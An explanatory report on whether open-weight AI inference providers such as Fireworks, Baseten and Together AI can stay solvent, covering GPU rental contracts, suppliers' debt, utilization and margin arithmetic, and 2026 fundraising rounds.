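# Can companies that serve open-weight AI models stay solvent when their computing and power are financed by debt?

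## What is an open-weight serving company, and who supplies its computing?

An open-weight serving company runs AI models that other organisations have published and charges customers to use them. Fireworks AI, Baseten, Together AI and Modal are among the best known. The industry calls them inference providers, because inference is the work a trained model does to answer a request. The business is young and growing fast. Fireworks puts its annualized revenue for July 2026 at $1 billion, according to *Who Sells AI Inference, Explained* (Sean, 2026). *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026) puts the company's annualized revenue at $250 million the previous October.

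Large models run on specialised chips called GPUs, and most serving companies rent theirs. The owners of the GPUs and of the buildings that house them have paid for much of this equipment with borrowed money, so a serving company can depend on a great deal of debt even if it has borrowed nothing itself.

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that its developer sets in training and that determine its output. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for download, and anyone the licence covers may run the model, modify it and charge others to use it. Together AI's *Announcing our $800M Series C to accelerate the shift to open-source AI* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Nemotron, MiniMax, Kimi and GLM among the main families, and estimates that companies building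 on open models cut their costs by 6 to 20 times. The estimate comes from a seller, and its one worked case is Decagon, a maker of customer-service agents, which cut its costs sixfold.

No host has exclusive rights to these models, and a host doesn't have to write its own software to serve them. Maheshwari's *The Inference Market Map* describes free programs, such as vLLM and SGLang, that turn a model file into a working service. Anyone with a rented GPU and some engineering skill can start a competing service.

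### What a host adds

Customers pay a host to run a model reliably for thousands of people at once, which is much harder than just getting it to run. Sacra's *GPU Clouds Adding Managed Inference APIs* compares two purchases by Hebbia, which makes AI research tools for finance. When Hebbia rented GPUs from Lambda, a company that owns them, its own staff had to allocate the chips, monitor and tune the model, and keep costs down. With Fireworks, Hebbia set targets for speed and the number of simultaneous requests, and Fireworks handled the rest. Sacra's *Managed Inference Reduces Rack Buyers* also lists failover, which moves requests to working machines when others break, as part of a host's service. It estimates that a product team can put a newly released model into a live application within hours.

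A large part of the service is adjusting capacity to each customer's traffic. Activant Capital describes hosts that charge only by the token (roughly a short word or part of one) and scale automatically from zero to thousands of simultaneous users and back. When a customer's traffic falls, the serving company still pays for the GPUs and hopes other customers will use them.

Hosts also compete on how many tokens they get out of a GPU. In *The efficient frontier of LLM inference* (2026), Kiely, who writes for Baseten, sorts the techniques for this into two groups. Some trade speed against volume. A larger batch, for example, lets one GPU handle more requests together, but each user waits longer. Others, such as speculative decoding, improve both. In speculative decoding, a method that needs little computing drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass. A serving company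 rents GPUs by the hour and often sells by the token, so extra tokens from the same hour, if customers want them, bring in revenue with no extra rent.

Fine-tuning means training a downloaded model further on a customer's own data. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026), most of Fireworks' traffic is custom work of this general kind. In the typical path described in Sacra's *BYOM Bridges API to Infrastructure*, a customer starts by paying with a credit card to use a public model, later uploads its own fine-tuned version, and eventually asks for GPUs that nobody else uses.

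According to BTW Media, Together AI charges by the token for shared service, by the minute for dedicated hardware, and by the hour for GPU clusters, which customers can reserve or rent on demand. The serving company bears the cost of idle chips under token pricing, but customers who reserve GPUs pay for them whether or not they use them.

### Where the customer's money goes

Suppose a business pays for a coding assistant that runs on an open-weight model. The assistant's maker pays a serving company to run the model. The serving company rents GPUs, often from a neocloud, a newer type of cloud company that owns GPUs and rents them out. It may also rent from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The neocloud may lease space from a landlord who owns the building and its power connection, and someone also has to buy the electricity.

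Each of these firms bills in a different unit, which makes the chain hard to follow. In *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (2026), the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz compares them in dollars per watt per year, which is a firm's yearly revenue or cost divided by the electrical capacity it uses. One dollar per watt equals $1 million per megawatt. The figures below are his, with each share restated as dollars out of a $100 payment.

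| Firm | What it sells | Receives, $ per watt per year | Receives from the $100 | Usual source of outside money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Software | 25.00 | $100 | New shares |
| Serving company | Tokens or GPU time | 15.00 | $60 | New shares |
| Neocloud | GPU rental | about 9 | $36 | Loans secured on GPUs and contracts |
| Landlord | Powered space | 1.98 | $8 | Construction debt, repaid from rent |
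| Power supplier | Electricity | 0.80 | $3 | Utility or power-plant debt |

The $9 is the most solid of these numbers. CoreWeave, the neocloud that Tunguz uses as his benchmark, reported $3.661 billion of revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Multiplying that by four and dividing by about 1.6 gigawatts of running capacity gives $9.15 per watt. The $15 comes from Tunguz's model of a single workload, in which customers pay for 65% of the capacity. The $25 rests on his assumption that the application keeps 40 cents of every dollar. His split also includes electricity in the landlord's $1.98. If a tenant pays for power on top of its rent, the neocloud keeps up to $0.80 less. The pass-through charges at CoreWeave's landlord Core Scientific suggest this may happen.

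Serving companies usually think in GPU-hours, so it helps to be able to convert. The rack in Tunguz's model, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and draws 150 to 180 kilowatts. The midpoint works out at about 2.3 kilowatts, or 2,300 watts, per GPU, including its share of the other equipment in the rack. A year has 8,760 hours. So:

$9 per watt × 2,300 watts ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $2.36 per GPU-hour

The two ends of the power range give $2.14 and $2.57. On this hardware, each dollar per watt per year is worth about 26 cents per GPU-hour. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that new four- and five-year contracts were moving to $20 million to $25 million per megawatt, which is roughly $5.25 to $6.55 per GPU-hour.

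Sacra's *Together AI* provides a check on the 2.3 kilowatts. It describes a planned project with Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, that would have 250 megawatts of power for 120,000 chips. That is 2.1 kilowatts per chip, the low end of the range for the rack.

Companies may count their megawatts differently, which would distort the conversion. A firm that includes the power for cooling will show fewer dollars per watt for the same hourly price. The $2.36 is also the cost of every hour the serving company pays for, including hours it doesn't sell. If customers pay for only 65% of those hours, the cost per hour sold is $3.63.

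### Who borrows

Serving companies have mostly raised money by selling shares. Reuters' *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks valued at $17.5 billion in latest funding* (2026) reports that Fireworks raised $1.51 billion this way in July, partly to expand its computing capacity. One exception is General Compute, which sells inference run on SambaNova's chips instead of GPUs. In the same month, it announced a debt facility that starts at $100 million and can grow to $400 million.

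Neoclouds routinely borrow because they have to buy expensive chips before the chips earn anything, and they can borrow against signed customer contracts. The borrower is often a separate company that exists only for one deal. TechIntelPro reports a $3.1 billion loan to one such CoreWeave company in 2026. Lambda (2026) announced a $926 million loan in August, also through a separate company, to buy GPUs for a single customer with an investment-grade credit rating. A day later, *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, described about $1 billion of debt for chips that Microsoft will lease, possibly the same deal. Stanciuc adds that Nebius, Europe's largest neocloud, finances itself in the same way.

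CoreWeave's net interest expense was $846 million in the third quarter of 2026, or 23% of its revenue. On Tunguz's scale, that is about $2.10 per watt per year, slightly more than a landlord charges for the building. At the rate above, it is about 55 cents per GPU-hour. Some of the interest was presumably on debt for equipment that was not yet generating revenue, so these figures overstate the interest on GPUs already in use.

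Data center landlords borrow to build and repay the loans from rent. The clearest public example involves Anthropic, a model developer and not a serving company, but the mechanism is the same. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces about $15.2 billion of debt across five data center projects. At one of them, Lake Mariner in New York, companies set up by the data center developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion. Fluidstack, a cloud company that Anthropic will pay, will rent the finished buildings, and its rent will repay the lenders. Another company borrows from separate lenders to buy the computers inside, and Anthropic's lease payments repay that loan.

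At the end of the supply chain, a utility borrows against the rates it can charge its customers, and an independent power plant often borrows against a contract to sell its output.

In the Lambda and Anthropic deals, lenders rely on tenants much larger than any serving company. Serving companies rent computing in a market where loans depend largely on other tenants' contracts. This gives lenders some protection if a serving company fails, but it also means a tenant that a serving company has never dealt with can put its supply at risk.

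### Firms that owe debt and firms whose suppliers owe it

If a neocloud defaults on its loans, a serving company that rents its GPUs is not in default, and renting them doesn't give the lenders a claim on the company. But the debt still affects the serving company. The neocloud has to charge enough to cover interest and principal, and it will want long commitments from its customers because its lenders want them. If the neocloud fails, the serving company may lose machines that its own customers depend on.

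The two positions can be similar, because a long rental contract can be a lot like a loan. A serving company that has promised to pay for reserved GPUs for several years, whether or not it uses them, owes fixed sums on fixed dates, as a borrower does. The main difference is that the serving company can leave when the contract ends, and the neocloud is left with the old chips and whatever they are still worth.

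A serving company's exposure depends on what it owns and what it has promised. Baseten, Fireworks and Modal all rented their entire capacity in May 2026, according to Renbarger and Weber, and Nexithon Technologies still described Fireworks as a renter in late October. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that some startups that had only leased chips have begun to buy them, because they are finding it harder to secure enough capacity. Buying gives a company more control over its supply, but also exposes it to the risk that its chips lose value. If it borrows to buy them, it also goes from renting its computing to financing it with debt.

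Together AI both rents computing and runs its own. It has rented GPUs from CoreWeave and Lambda, and Sacra says that a growing share of its capacity comes from its own data centers, including one in Maryland that opened in July 2025. Palazzolo, Ma and colleagues reported that it was starting to buy Nvidia chips in substantial numbers. But capacity that carries a serving company's name may not be on its balance sheet. When Together AI raised $800 million in July 2026, it also secured commitments for more than 500 megawatts of computing "to be capitalized independently by our new investors". Those investors, or companies they set up, will fund the hardware. The important figure for Together AI is how much it has promised to pay them to use it, but the company gave no terms.

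Other firms, such as Crusoe and Nebius, own GPUs, rent most of them out and sell tokens as a sideline. Selling tokens gives them another use for chips they already have to pay for. Nebius told shareholders that its token business, Token Factory, was approaching a run rate of several hundred million dollars a year. Sean compares this with revenue of $973.8 million from Nebius's AI cloud in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $3.9 billion a year.

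Lambda often appears on the same list, but it has left the business. It gave 25 September 2025 as the closing date for its token service. Sacra's *No side quests for Lambda* (2026) explains that the company wanted its GPUs for multi-year contracts with predictable use. Lambda owned its chips and so paid no markup to a neocloud, but it still preferred renting them out on long contracts to selling tokens, perhaps partly because lenders prefer that too.

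### Three tests of sustainability

"Financially sustainable" can mean at least three things, and a serving company can pass one test while failing another.

A serving company passes the margin test if its gross profit covers its operating costs, such as engineers and sales staff. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of the service, which is mostly GPU rent.

A company passes the cash test if it can meet its obligations when they fall due. It can be profitable over a whole year and still fail if a large bill is due in January and its customers don't pay until June.

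The equity test asks whether the company could carry on if investors stopped buying new shares.

A company can pass one of these tests and fail another. A hypothetical company bills customers $100 million a year, pays $60 million in GPU rent and spends $30 million on everything else, so it passes the margin test with $10 million to spare. Its supplier then asks for $30 million in advance to reserve next year's GPUs, but the company has only $15 million in the bank. Without new money it fails the cash test, even though it still passes the margin test. If it sells shares to cover the prepayment, it passes the cash test too. But if it has to sell shares every year to cover ever larger prepayments, it fails the equity test, and one bad year in the stock or venture market could put it out of business.

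Real companies are harder to judge from outside, because growth and weakness can both lead a company to raise money often. Maheshwari puts Baseten's valuation at $5 billion in January 2026. Dina (2026), in *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round*, puts it at $13 billion in June and reported in November that the company was raising again at up to $30 billion. TrustList's *Baseten raises $3bn Series G at $30bn to run companies' own models* puts the eventual round at $3 billion and cites the company's statement that recurring revenue had tripled since its previous round that year. A company growing that fast keeps needing more GPUs and has good reason to sell shares while the price is high, so its fundraising record doesn't show whether it would survive without the next round. That depends on how much spending it could cut if the funding stopped, and the GPU rent it has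 already committed to is the hardest to cut.

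## How do serving companies pay for GPUs?

How long a serving company must pay for a GPU depends on how the company obtained it. It may be able to return some GPUs within the hour but have to keep paying for others until 2031.

| Arrangement | When the serving company pays | When market rents change | What it owes if its customers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand rental | By the hour, as it uses the GPUs | Its price changes almost at once | Nothing once it returns the GPUs |
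| Reservation for some months | Usually monthly | Its price changes at renewal | Rent to the end of the term |
| Take-or-pay contract, three to five years | A prepayment, then monthly | Its price stays the same, so it gains if rents rise and loses if they fall | Every remaining payment |
| Revenue sharing | As its own customers pay | The GPU owner shares the gain or loss | Little, unless it guaranteed a minimum |
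| Equipment lease | Monthly, plus space and power | Its payment stays the same; the leasing company usually bears the machines' later value | The remaining lease payments, plus any space it has rented |
| Purchase | On or before delivery | It bears the whole change in what the chips can earn | Nothing on chips it bought with cash; the balance of any loan |

A company can combine these, for example by reserving enough GPUs for its usual traffic and renting more by the hour at busy times.

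### Short rentals

On-demand rental suits a serving company whose customers can leave at any time, because the company can stop paying for GPUs that no longer bring in revenue. But GPU owners normally charge more for hourly rental because it gives them no assured income. In a shortage, they may have no GPUs left to rent by the hour.

Tuhin Srivastava, Baseten's chief executive, described such a shortage in *Baseten CEO Tuhin Srivastava on the AI Inference Crunch, Custom Models* (2026), a No Priors podcast interview released on 1 May. He said Baseten's GPUs were running at around 95% utilization most of the time, but he didn't say whether that counted only work billed to customers. The company held a meeting at 4 p.m. every day to work out how to meet demand with its existing capacity.

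Baseten was renting from 18 clouds and could get its software running on a new supplier's machines in half a day or less, so it could take capacity almost anywhere it was available. But Srivastava considered only about a dozen clouds good, and three or four of them top tier. Some of the others had never run a data center before.

Reserving GPUs for several months secures the chips and their price, but only until the reservation ends. In June, Srivastava said Baseten's suppliers had told it to expect a price increase of about 94% when its leases on Nvidia's B200 chips came up for renewal in October (Wallstreetcn, *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double*, 2026).

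An increase that large can wipe out a host's gross profit. In Tunguz's breakdown, the host pays $36 in rent out of every $60 it receives, or 60% of its revenue. If all its rents rose by 94% and it didn't raise prices, rent would be 116% of revenue. If only a fifth of its GPUs came up for renewal, rent would be about 71%. So a host can limit the damage by staggering its renewal dates and by signing customer contracts that let it raise prices.

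### Take-or-pay contracts

A longer contract puts off the next renewal, but the supplier wants a larger commitment in return. Srivastava told No Priors that a buyer who wanted about a thousand B200s from a good cloud would have to sign for at least three to five years, and would probably pay 20 to 30% of the total contract value in advance. Suppliers had been asking for longer terms over the previous six months. (Podcast Digest's *Baseten CEO Tuhin Srivastava on Custom Models, and Building the Inference Cloud* gives the chip as the GB200, a different Nvidia product, but its own quotation from the interview has B200.)

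This is one buyer's account of the market. Srivastava didn't say how much of Baseten's capacity it had taken on these terms.

A four-year, $300 million contract would rent about 2,140 GPUs at an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour. If 25% is due up front, the serving company must pay $75 million before it sells any tokens. It then pays the other $225 million in 48 monthly installments of about $4.7 million.

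Suppose rent is again 60% of revenue and staff and other costs are another 30%. Suppose also, generously, that customers use all the planned capacity from the first day and pay immediately.

| | Per month | Over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Received from customers | $10.4 million | $500 million |
| Rent still due after the prepayment | $4.7 million | $225 million |
| Staff and other costs | $3.1 million | $150 million |
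| Cash left | $2.6 million | $125 million |

After accounting for the $75 million prepayment, the company makes $50 million over the four years, or 10% of revenue, but it takes 29 months to recover the prepayment. If the supplier applies the prepayment to the last year's rent instead of spreading it over the whole term, the monthly bill rises to $6.25 million and the company doesn't recover its money until the 42nd month. Customers who pay 45 days late tie up another $15.6 million.

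### Where the $75 million comes from

A company that already has contracts like this one could use the cash they produce to fund new prepayments. Each contract brings in about $31 million a year after costs, so 2.4 of them fund one new prepayment a year. On these assumptions, a serving company can pay for capacity growth of roughly 40% a year without outside money. Baseten is growing much faster than that. Its *Announcing our Series F* reports that revenue grew 20-fold in a year.

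The serving company could also ask its customers to pay in advance. If they reserved half the capacity in the example on the same terms, they would pay $62.5 million up front, which covers most of what the supplier wants. Customers would then be committed to that half for as long as the serving company is. It matters a great deal how closely Baseten, Fireworks or Together AI match their customers' commitments to their own, but private companies rarely publish this.

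The company could borrow the $75 million, but at an assumed interest rate of 12%, it would owe $9 million in interest in the first year, while the contract makes an average profit of only $12.5 million a year. The company would also have to repay the principal, possibly before it had recovered the prepayment.

Selling shares avoids the interest and repayment date that come with debt, which helps explain why these companies keep selling them. Srivastava said Baseten had "very interesting working capital requirements", meaning it has to pay for capacity well before that capacity brings in money. When the hosts asked whether this affected his thinking about going public, he said it would make a company list sooner.

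A company that prepays 25% of its computing contracts can sign for $4 of computing with each dollar it raises from investors. If Baseten had spent its whole $1.5 billion June round on such prepayments, it would have signed for $6 billion of computing. It would then owe $4.5 billion in fixed payments, three times what it had raised, even with no loans.

### If the customers leave

Suppose every customer in the example leaves after a year. The serving company still owes about $169 million in monthly payments, and it has prepaid $56 million for computing it no longer needs. If the contract allows, it could try to rent the GPUs to someone else, but it would have to accept the market price at the time.

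None of Baseten's 30 largest customers had ever left, Srivastava said in May, and its net dollar retention was about 400%, meaning that customers it had a year earlier were spending about four times as much.

But Baseten's revenue has grown 20-fold in a year. If it earned $1 a year ago and earns $20 now, the customers it had then account for only about $4 of the $20. The other $16, or 80%, comes from customers who joined within the past year. The 80% is rough because the two figures behind it are a month or so apart and may not cover exactly the same period. Most of Baseten's revenue therefore comes from customers who haven't had much time to leave, while a new GPU contract lasts three to five years.

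A few large customers may also account for much of the business. Apoorv Agrawal is a partner at Altimeter, one of the investors that led Baseten's June round. In a television interview posted on Dailymotion, he repeated an estimate that about 35 companies drive 99% of all inference. The top four or five are AI labs, and he named Cursor, Harvey, Abridge and OpenEvidence, all Baseten customers, among the next 30. The estimate sounds too neat to rely on, but if it's even roughly right, losing one customer could leave a host with a large block of idle GPUs.

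### Sharing revenue, leasing and using the customer's GPUs

Revenue sharing moves some of this risk to the owner of the GPUs. Suppose a host sells $10 million of tokens a month and pays the owner 60%, or $6 million. If token prices halve and volume stays the same, the owner gets $3 million and the host keeps $2 million. Under a fixed rent of $6 million, the host would owe $1 million more than it took in.

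An owner with loans to repay has good reason to refuse such a deal, because its payments don't fall when token prices do. It may ask for a guaranteed minimum, and the higher the minimum, the closer the deal comes to take-or-pay.

In an equipment lease, the serving company pays a finance company to use particular machines and arranges the building, power and technicians itself. The finance company usually takes the machines back when the lease ends and bears the loss if they are worth less than it expected. Some leases instead require the serving company to buy the machines or guarantee their resale price, so the serving company bears that loss.

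US accounting rules require companies to record most leases longer than a year as liabilities. A cloud service contract can stay off the balance sheet if it doesn't give the customer control of particular machines. Two serving companies with the same monthly payments can therefore appear to owe very different amounts.

Together AI's 500-megawatt agreement with its new investors may work somewhat like a lease. Its terms are unpublished, so the market price is the best available guide to its cost. At CoreWeave's average of about $9 per watt per year, 500 megawatts would cost $4.5 billion a year. *Inference is Accelerating* (Vickery and Sarracino, 2026) puts Together AI's annualized revenue at just over $1 billion in August. The capacity will presumably arrive in stages, and the investors may charge less or take a share of revenue. But if Together AI has agreed to pay close to the market price,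 it will need to grow to several times its current size to afford it.

Some hosts can also run their software on GPUs that the customer already pays for. Contrary Research describes a version of Baseten's service that runs in the customer's own cloud and sends work to Baseten's cloud when traffic is high. The customer pays for the everyday capacity, and Baseten has to find GPUs only for the peaks, though it may need to keep some idle so that they are available.

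### The share sales of 2026

Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI raised about $7.1 billion between them in the five rounds below.

| Company | Announced | Raised | Revenue at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten | January | $300 million | $200 million annualized in December 2025, by Sacra's estimate |
| Baseten | June | $1.5 billion | 20 times the year before; the company gave no dollar figure |
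| Fireworks | 16 July | $1.5 billion | $1 billion annualized |
| Together AI | July | $800 million | Just over $1 billion annualized |
| Baseten | 3 December | $3 billion | Three times the June level; no dollar figure |

In June, Baseten sold shares at two prices, which valued the company at $11 billion and $13 billion. *Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it did so again in December, at $26 billion and $30 billion. The headlines used the higher valuation each time, so investors paid less per share on average than those valuations imply.

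Srivastava said in June that Baseten needed the money to pay for a lot of computing and to hire engineers. The company's announcement also lists computing first, ahead of software and staff, but gives no amounts for each, so it's impossible to tell how much of the $1.5 billion went to GPU suppliers as prepayments.

Revenue figures also need careful reading because the industry uses three measures that can differ widely. Bookings are the total value of signed contracts. Recognized revenue is what the company records in its accounts for service it has delivered. Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a customer signs a three-year, $36 million contract that starts on 1 December, the serving company has $36 million of bookings and $12 million of annualized revenue, but only $1 million of recognized revenue that year.

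The dollar figures in the table are all annualized. Baseten uses the term "annual recurring revenue", but a company that bills by use has no guarantee that its customers will use as much next month.

Baseten's recognized revenue for 2026 may be less than half its current annualized revenue, on a rough estimate. Sacra's *Baseten* puts annualized revenue at $600 million in March 2026. If it was no lower in June and has since tripled, it is now at least $1.8 billion. If it rose linearly from $200 million to $600 million by March, stayed there until June, then rose linearly to $1.8 billion, recognized revenue for the year would be about $850 million.

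In May, Sarah Guo, one of the podcast's hosts and an investor in Baseten, said the company expected more than $1 billion of revenue this year. That figure is similar, though she didn't say how revenue was measured. Baseten has had to pay this year's GPU bills from roughly $850 million to $1 billion of sales, plus the money it raised. If it has signed contracts for next year based on $1.8 billion of sales, it needs customers to keep spending at December's rate.

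### Why some companies have begun to buy chips

The Information reported that the shortage of rental capacity has already led some hosts to buy instead of rent. Baseten may follow, since Faisal reports that Srivastava plans to buy data center capacity, which could mean chips, space or both.

The new rental terms also weaken the case for renting. Hosts used to rent partly so that they could leave, and a five-year take-or-pay contract removes that option. The prepayment narrows the gap in upfront cash between renting and buying. At $4 per GPU-hour, 25% of a four-year contract comes to about $35,000 per GPU. Assuming a GPU and its share of the server and network cost $50,000 to buy, that is 70% of the purchase price, and the renter won't own the hardware when the contract ends.

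Owning GPUs would also let hosts avoid the supplier's markup, which lowered some hosts' gross margins in the past, according to The Information's *Boom Times for Inference Providers?*.

But buying GPUs doesn't solve an immediate shortage. In June, Srivastava put the wait for 1,000 GPUs at 12 to 15 months, so a company that ordered then would get them between June and September 2027. It would also need a building with enough power and people to run the machines. By the time the chips arrived, Nvidia might be selling better ones.

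A company that borrows to buy chips has to make the loan payments even if the chips stand idle, as a neocloud does, while one that pays cash owes nobody for them. General Compute has chosen to borrow, with a facility of up to $400 million. Srivastava told No Priors that he had "learned a lot about debt recently", but he didn't describe any loan to Baseten.

A chip maker can also help its customers pay by lending to them or letting them pay later, which is known as vendor financing. Nvidia has bought shares instead. It invested in Fireworks and took part in Baseten's funding rounds in January, as Baseten announced, and in December. The companies don't have to repay that money, so it's safer for them than a supplier's loan. But some of it probably returns to Nvidia through the neoclouds that buy its chips or the companies' own purchases. If Nvidia's sales fell, these companies could lose an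 investor just when other investors were also becoming cautious.

Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI are private companies, so they don't have to publish their accounts. Baseten's June announcement gives no figures for its cash, debts or the GPU payments it has committed to.

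## Does selling tokens earn more than the GPUs cost?

A GPU earns more than its rent only if customers pay for enough of its time. What it brings in depends on how fast it can produce tokens, their price, and how much of its capacity customers use:

revenue per GPU-hour = tokens per hour at full load × price per token × utilization

gross margin = (revenue per GPU-hour − cost per GPU-hour) ÷ revenue per GPU-hour

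Suppose a GPU costs $4 an hour and can produce 8 million tokens in that time, which sell for $1 per million. At full load it would bring in $8. At 80% utilization it brings in $6.40, for a gross margin of 37.5%. At 60% the margin is 17%, and at 40% the company loses 80 cents an hour. It breaks even at 50%, which is the GPU's cost divided by its revenue at full load:

break-even utilization = cost per GPU-hour ÷ revenue per GPU-hour at full load

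Rent doesn't fall when traffic does, so profit falls much faster than revenue. In this example, going from 80% to 60% utilization cuts revenue by a quarter and gross profit by two thirds.

The price in the formula is an average, because hosts usually charge more for the tokens a model generates than for those in the prompt, and least for prompt text it has processed recently. If a customer reserves whole GPUs by the hour, the host's margin is the difference between the hourly price it charges and the hourly price it pays.

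*SnowballCost* (2026) derives the same break-even condition for a server handling very long responses. When most requests in a batch have finished and a few long ones are still running, the server produces fewer tokens per second but costs just as much per second. New requests can make up for the lost output if enough of them are arriving.

### Getting more tokens from a GPU

To write each token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, and it does very little arithmetic on each byte it reads. Most of its computing power therefore sits idle when it serves one person. Batching helps because the GPU reads the weights once for everyone in the batch. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) estimates that an Nvidia H100 could serve about 148 people at once before arithmetic became the limit, if the model were a conventional one with weights compressed to 4 bits each.

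In one example, eight H100s run DeepSeek-R1, a large open model. Serving 16 people at once, at 17 tokens per second each, costs about $21 per million tokens. Serving 100 people at once lowers the cost to $9.41 per million tokens, but each person gets 6 tokens per second, which is slower than people read.

DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, as most of the largest open models now are. Part of such a model is divided into many blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which saves a lot of arithmetic. But all the experts must still be in memory, and because R1 sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, each expert processes on average only one thirty-second of the batch. Yuan and Long estimate that it would take about 4,700 simultaneous users to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy, and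 that eight H100s have enough memory for only about 2,200.

Large hosts avoid this by spreading the experts over many servers and sending all their traffic for the model through those servers. Yuan and Long put the cost at $0.26 per million tokens on a cluster of 96 GPUs, about an eightieth of the $21 on a single server. They use the comparison to argue for a different chip for small operators, so they may have chosen a single-server case that makes the cost look high. But even a much smaller gap would explain why a company with modest traffic might pay a host a large markup and still save money.

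Quantization means storing the weights with fewer bits, so the GPU has less to read. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured the effect of going from 16 bits to 8 bits on H100s. Peak output rose by 69 to 74% on two mixture-of-experts models and by 31% on a conventional one. On the older A100, which has no built-in support for the 8-bit format, the conventional model got slower. Quantization can also make a model's answers worse, although Kiely writes that hosts can often gain a lot of speed with little or no loss of quality.

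With prompt caching, a host keeps the results of processing text a model has read and reuses them when the same text is sent again. A coding assistant, for example, may send nearly the same instructions and files with every request. Vickery and Sarracino report that the serving program SGLang produced up to 6.4 times as many tokens in its developers' original tests on requests that shared a lot of text. They also credit vLLM's method of managing GPU memory with a two- to fourfold gain. Both programs are free, so a host's rivals can have these gains too.

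Speculative decoding uses some of the GPU's computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle, since checking several drafted tokens takes about as long as writing one. It helps less when batches are large, because less capacity is idle and wrong guesses waste some of it. Its main commercial value may be speed, which customers may pay extra for even if the host gets no more tokens per GPU. The coding company Cursor reported about 1,000 tokens per second on Fireworks, around 13 times the speed of a standard Llama 70B model (Bordeaux, 2026, *Fireworks AI*).

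### What idle time costs

These techniques let a GPU produce more tokens, but the host still needs customers to buy them. Patil ran Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, on the same pair of H100s at different levels of traffic. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request per second and $0.87 at 25 requests per second. Across all the models tested, tokens cost between 2.5 and 24 times as much at one to ten requests per second as they did at full load.

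The experiment also shows that "utilization" can be misleading. Nvidia's monitoring tool counts the time when a GPU is running any program, so a GPU can appear busy while handling a single request and producing a small fraction of the tokens it could. If Baseten's 95% utilization was measured this way, its GPUs may be able to produce many more tokens than that figure suggests. If it means 95% of the tokens they could produce and sell, Baseten is doing far better than Tunguz assumes for a typical host.

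Hosts need spare capacity because demand is uneven. If traffic at the busiest hour is twice the average and a host rents enough GPUs for that hour all day, its average utilization can't exceed 50%. It can raise utilization by serving customers who are busy at different times, or by renting some GPUs only for the peak.

A provider can also put many customers on the same GPUs, even if each has its own version of a model. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without altering the original weights. Cresta, which makes software for call centers, runs thousands of adapters on one base model at Fireworks, according to Bordeaux. If each version needed its own GPU, most of those GPUs would be idle most of the time.

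Hosts can sell idle capacity at a discount. Sacra reports that Together AI charges half price for work that can wait up to 24 hours. In the example of the GPU rented for $4 an hour, suppose regular customers use 60% of its capacity and the host sells another 20% at half price. The discounted work adds 80 cents an hour in revenue without raising the rent, so gross profit doubles from 80 cents to $1.60 an hour.

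A host can charge more for faster service and less to customers who are willing to wait. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) models a seller that offers a fast service and a slow one on different hardware and lets customers choose. With costs based on H100 and B200 servers, the seller earns 26 to 66% more profit than it could from the more profitable service alone. This assumes the seller can set the most profitable prices, which is harder when other hosts sell the same model.

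### The rent at which the margin disappears

The host in Tunguz's breakdown pays $9 per watt per year to rent GPUs and bills $15, a gross margin of 40%. It bills that much at 65% utilization and would bill $23.08 at full load, so it needs 39% utilization to cover that rent.

The host needs more than that to cover its other costs. If staff and everything else cost $4.50 per watt, or 30% of the $15 in revenue, the host breaks even overall at 58% utilization. At the assumed 65%, it makes a profit only if rent stays below $10.50 per watt, just 17% above the $9 rent.

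New contracts cost far more. Intrator put CoreWeave's new four- and five-year contracts at $20 to $25 per watt, and the table shows how those prices would affect the same host if nothing else changed.

| GPU rent, $ per watt per year | Rent per GPU-hour | Gross margin at 65% utilization | Break-even utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $2.36 | 40% | 39% |
| 15 | $3.94 | 0% | 65% |
| 20 | $5.25 | −33% | 87% |
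| 25 | $6.56 | −67% | 108% |

At $25, the host would lose money even if customers used every GPU all the time. Some capacity costs even more. Tunguz quotes Intrator as saying that CoreWeave was selling some capacity for more than $40 million per megawatt, or $40 per watt. Tunguz also cites a securities filing in which Anthropic disclosed paying up to $13 per GPU-hour for short-term computing. A host could afford such prices only during brief peaks in demand, or for a customer it badly wanted to keep.

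These are modeled estimates, and Tunguz, a startup investor at Theory Ventures, warns that the error could be large. They cover one workload, a mixture-of-experts model with 552 billion parameters running on Nvidia's GB300 racks, with 87 to 90% of prompt text already in the cache. A host with less repetitive prompts would need more computation for the same number of tokens.

The rent and the hardware in the model also don't quite match. The $9 is CoreWeave's average across its whole fleet, including older chips on older contracts, but the GB300 is a recent product. The 40% margin therefore assumes that a host rents GB300s at that fleet-wide average. A host that signed early may have that price, but one signing now probably won't get it.

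Most hosts will pay a mix of old and new rents. If a host in Tunguz's model pays $9 for its existing GPUs and $20 for new ones, its gross margin falls to zero when new contracts make up 55% of its capacity. If new GPUs rent for $25, the margin falls to zero at 38%.

A fast-growing host gets little protection from cheap old leases, because they cover a shrinking share of its GPUs. Faisal reports that Baseten's recurring revenue has tripled in the six months since June. If revenue per GPU hasn't changed, two thirds of its GPUs have arrived since then. Baseten may have agreed prices for many of them before the latest increases, so this doesn't show that it is losing money.

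### Better chips and dearer tokens

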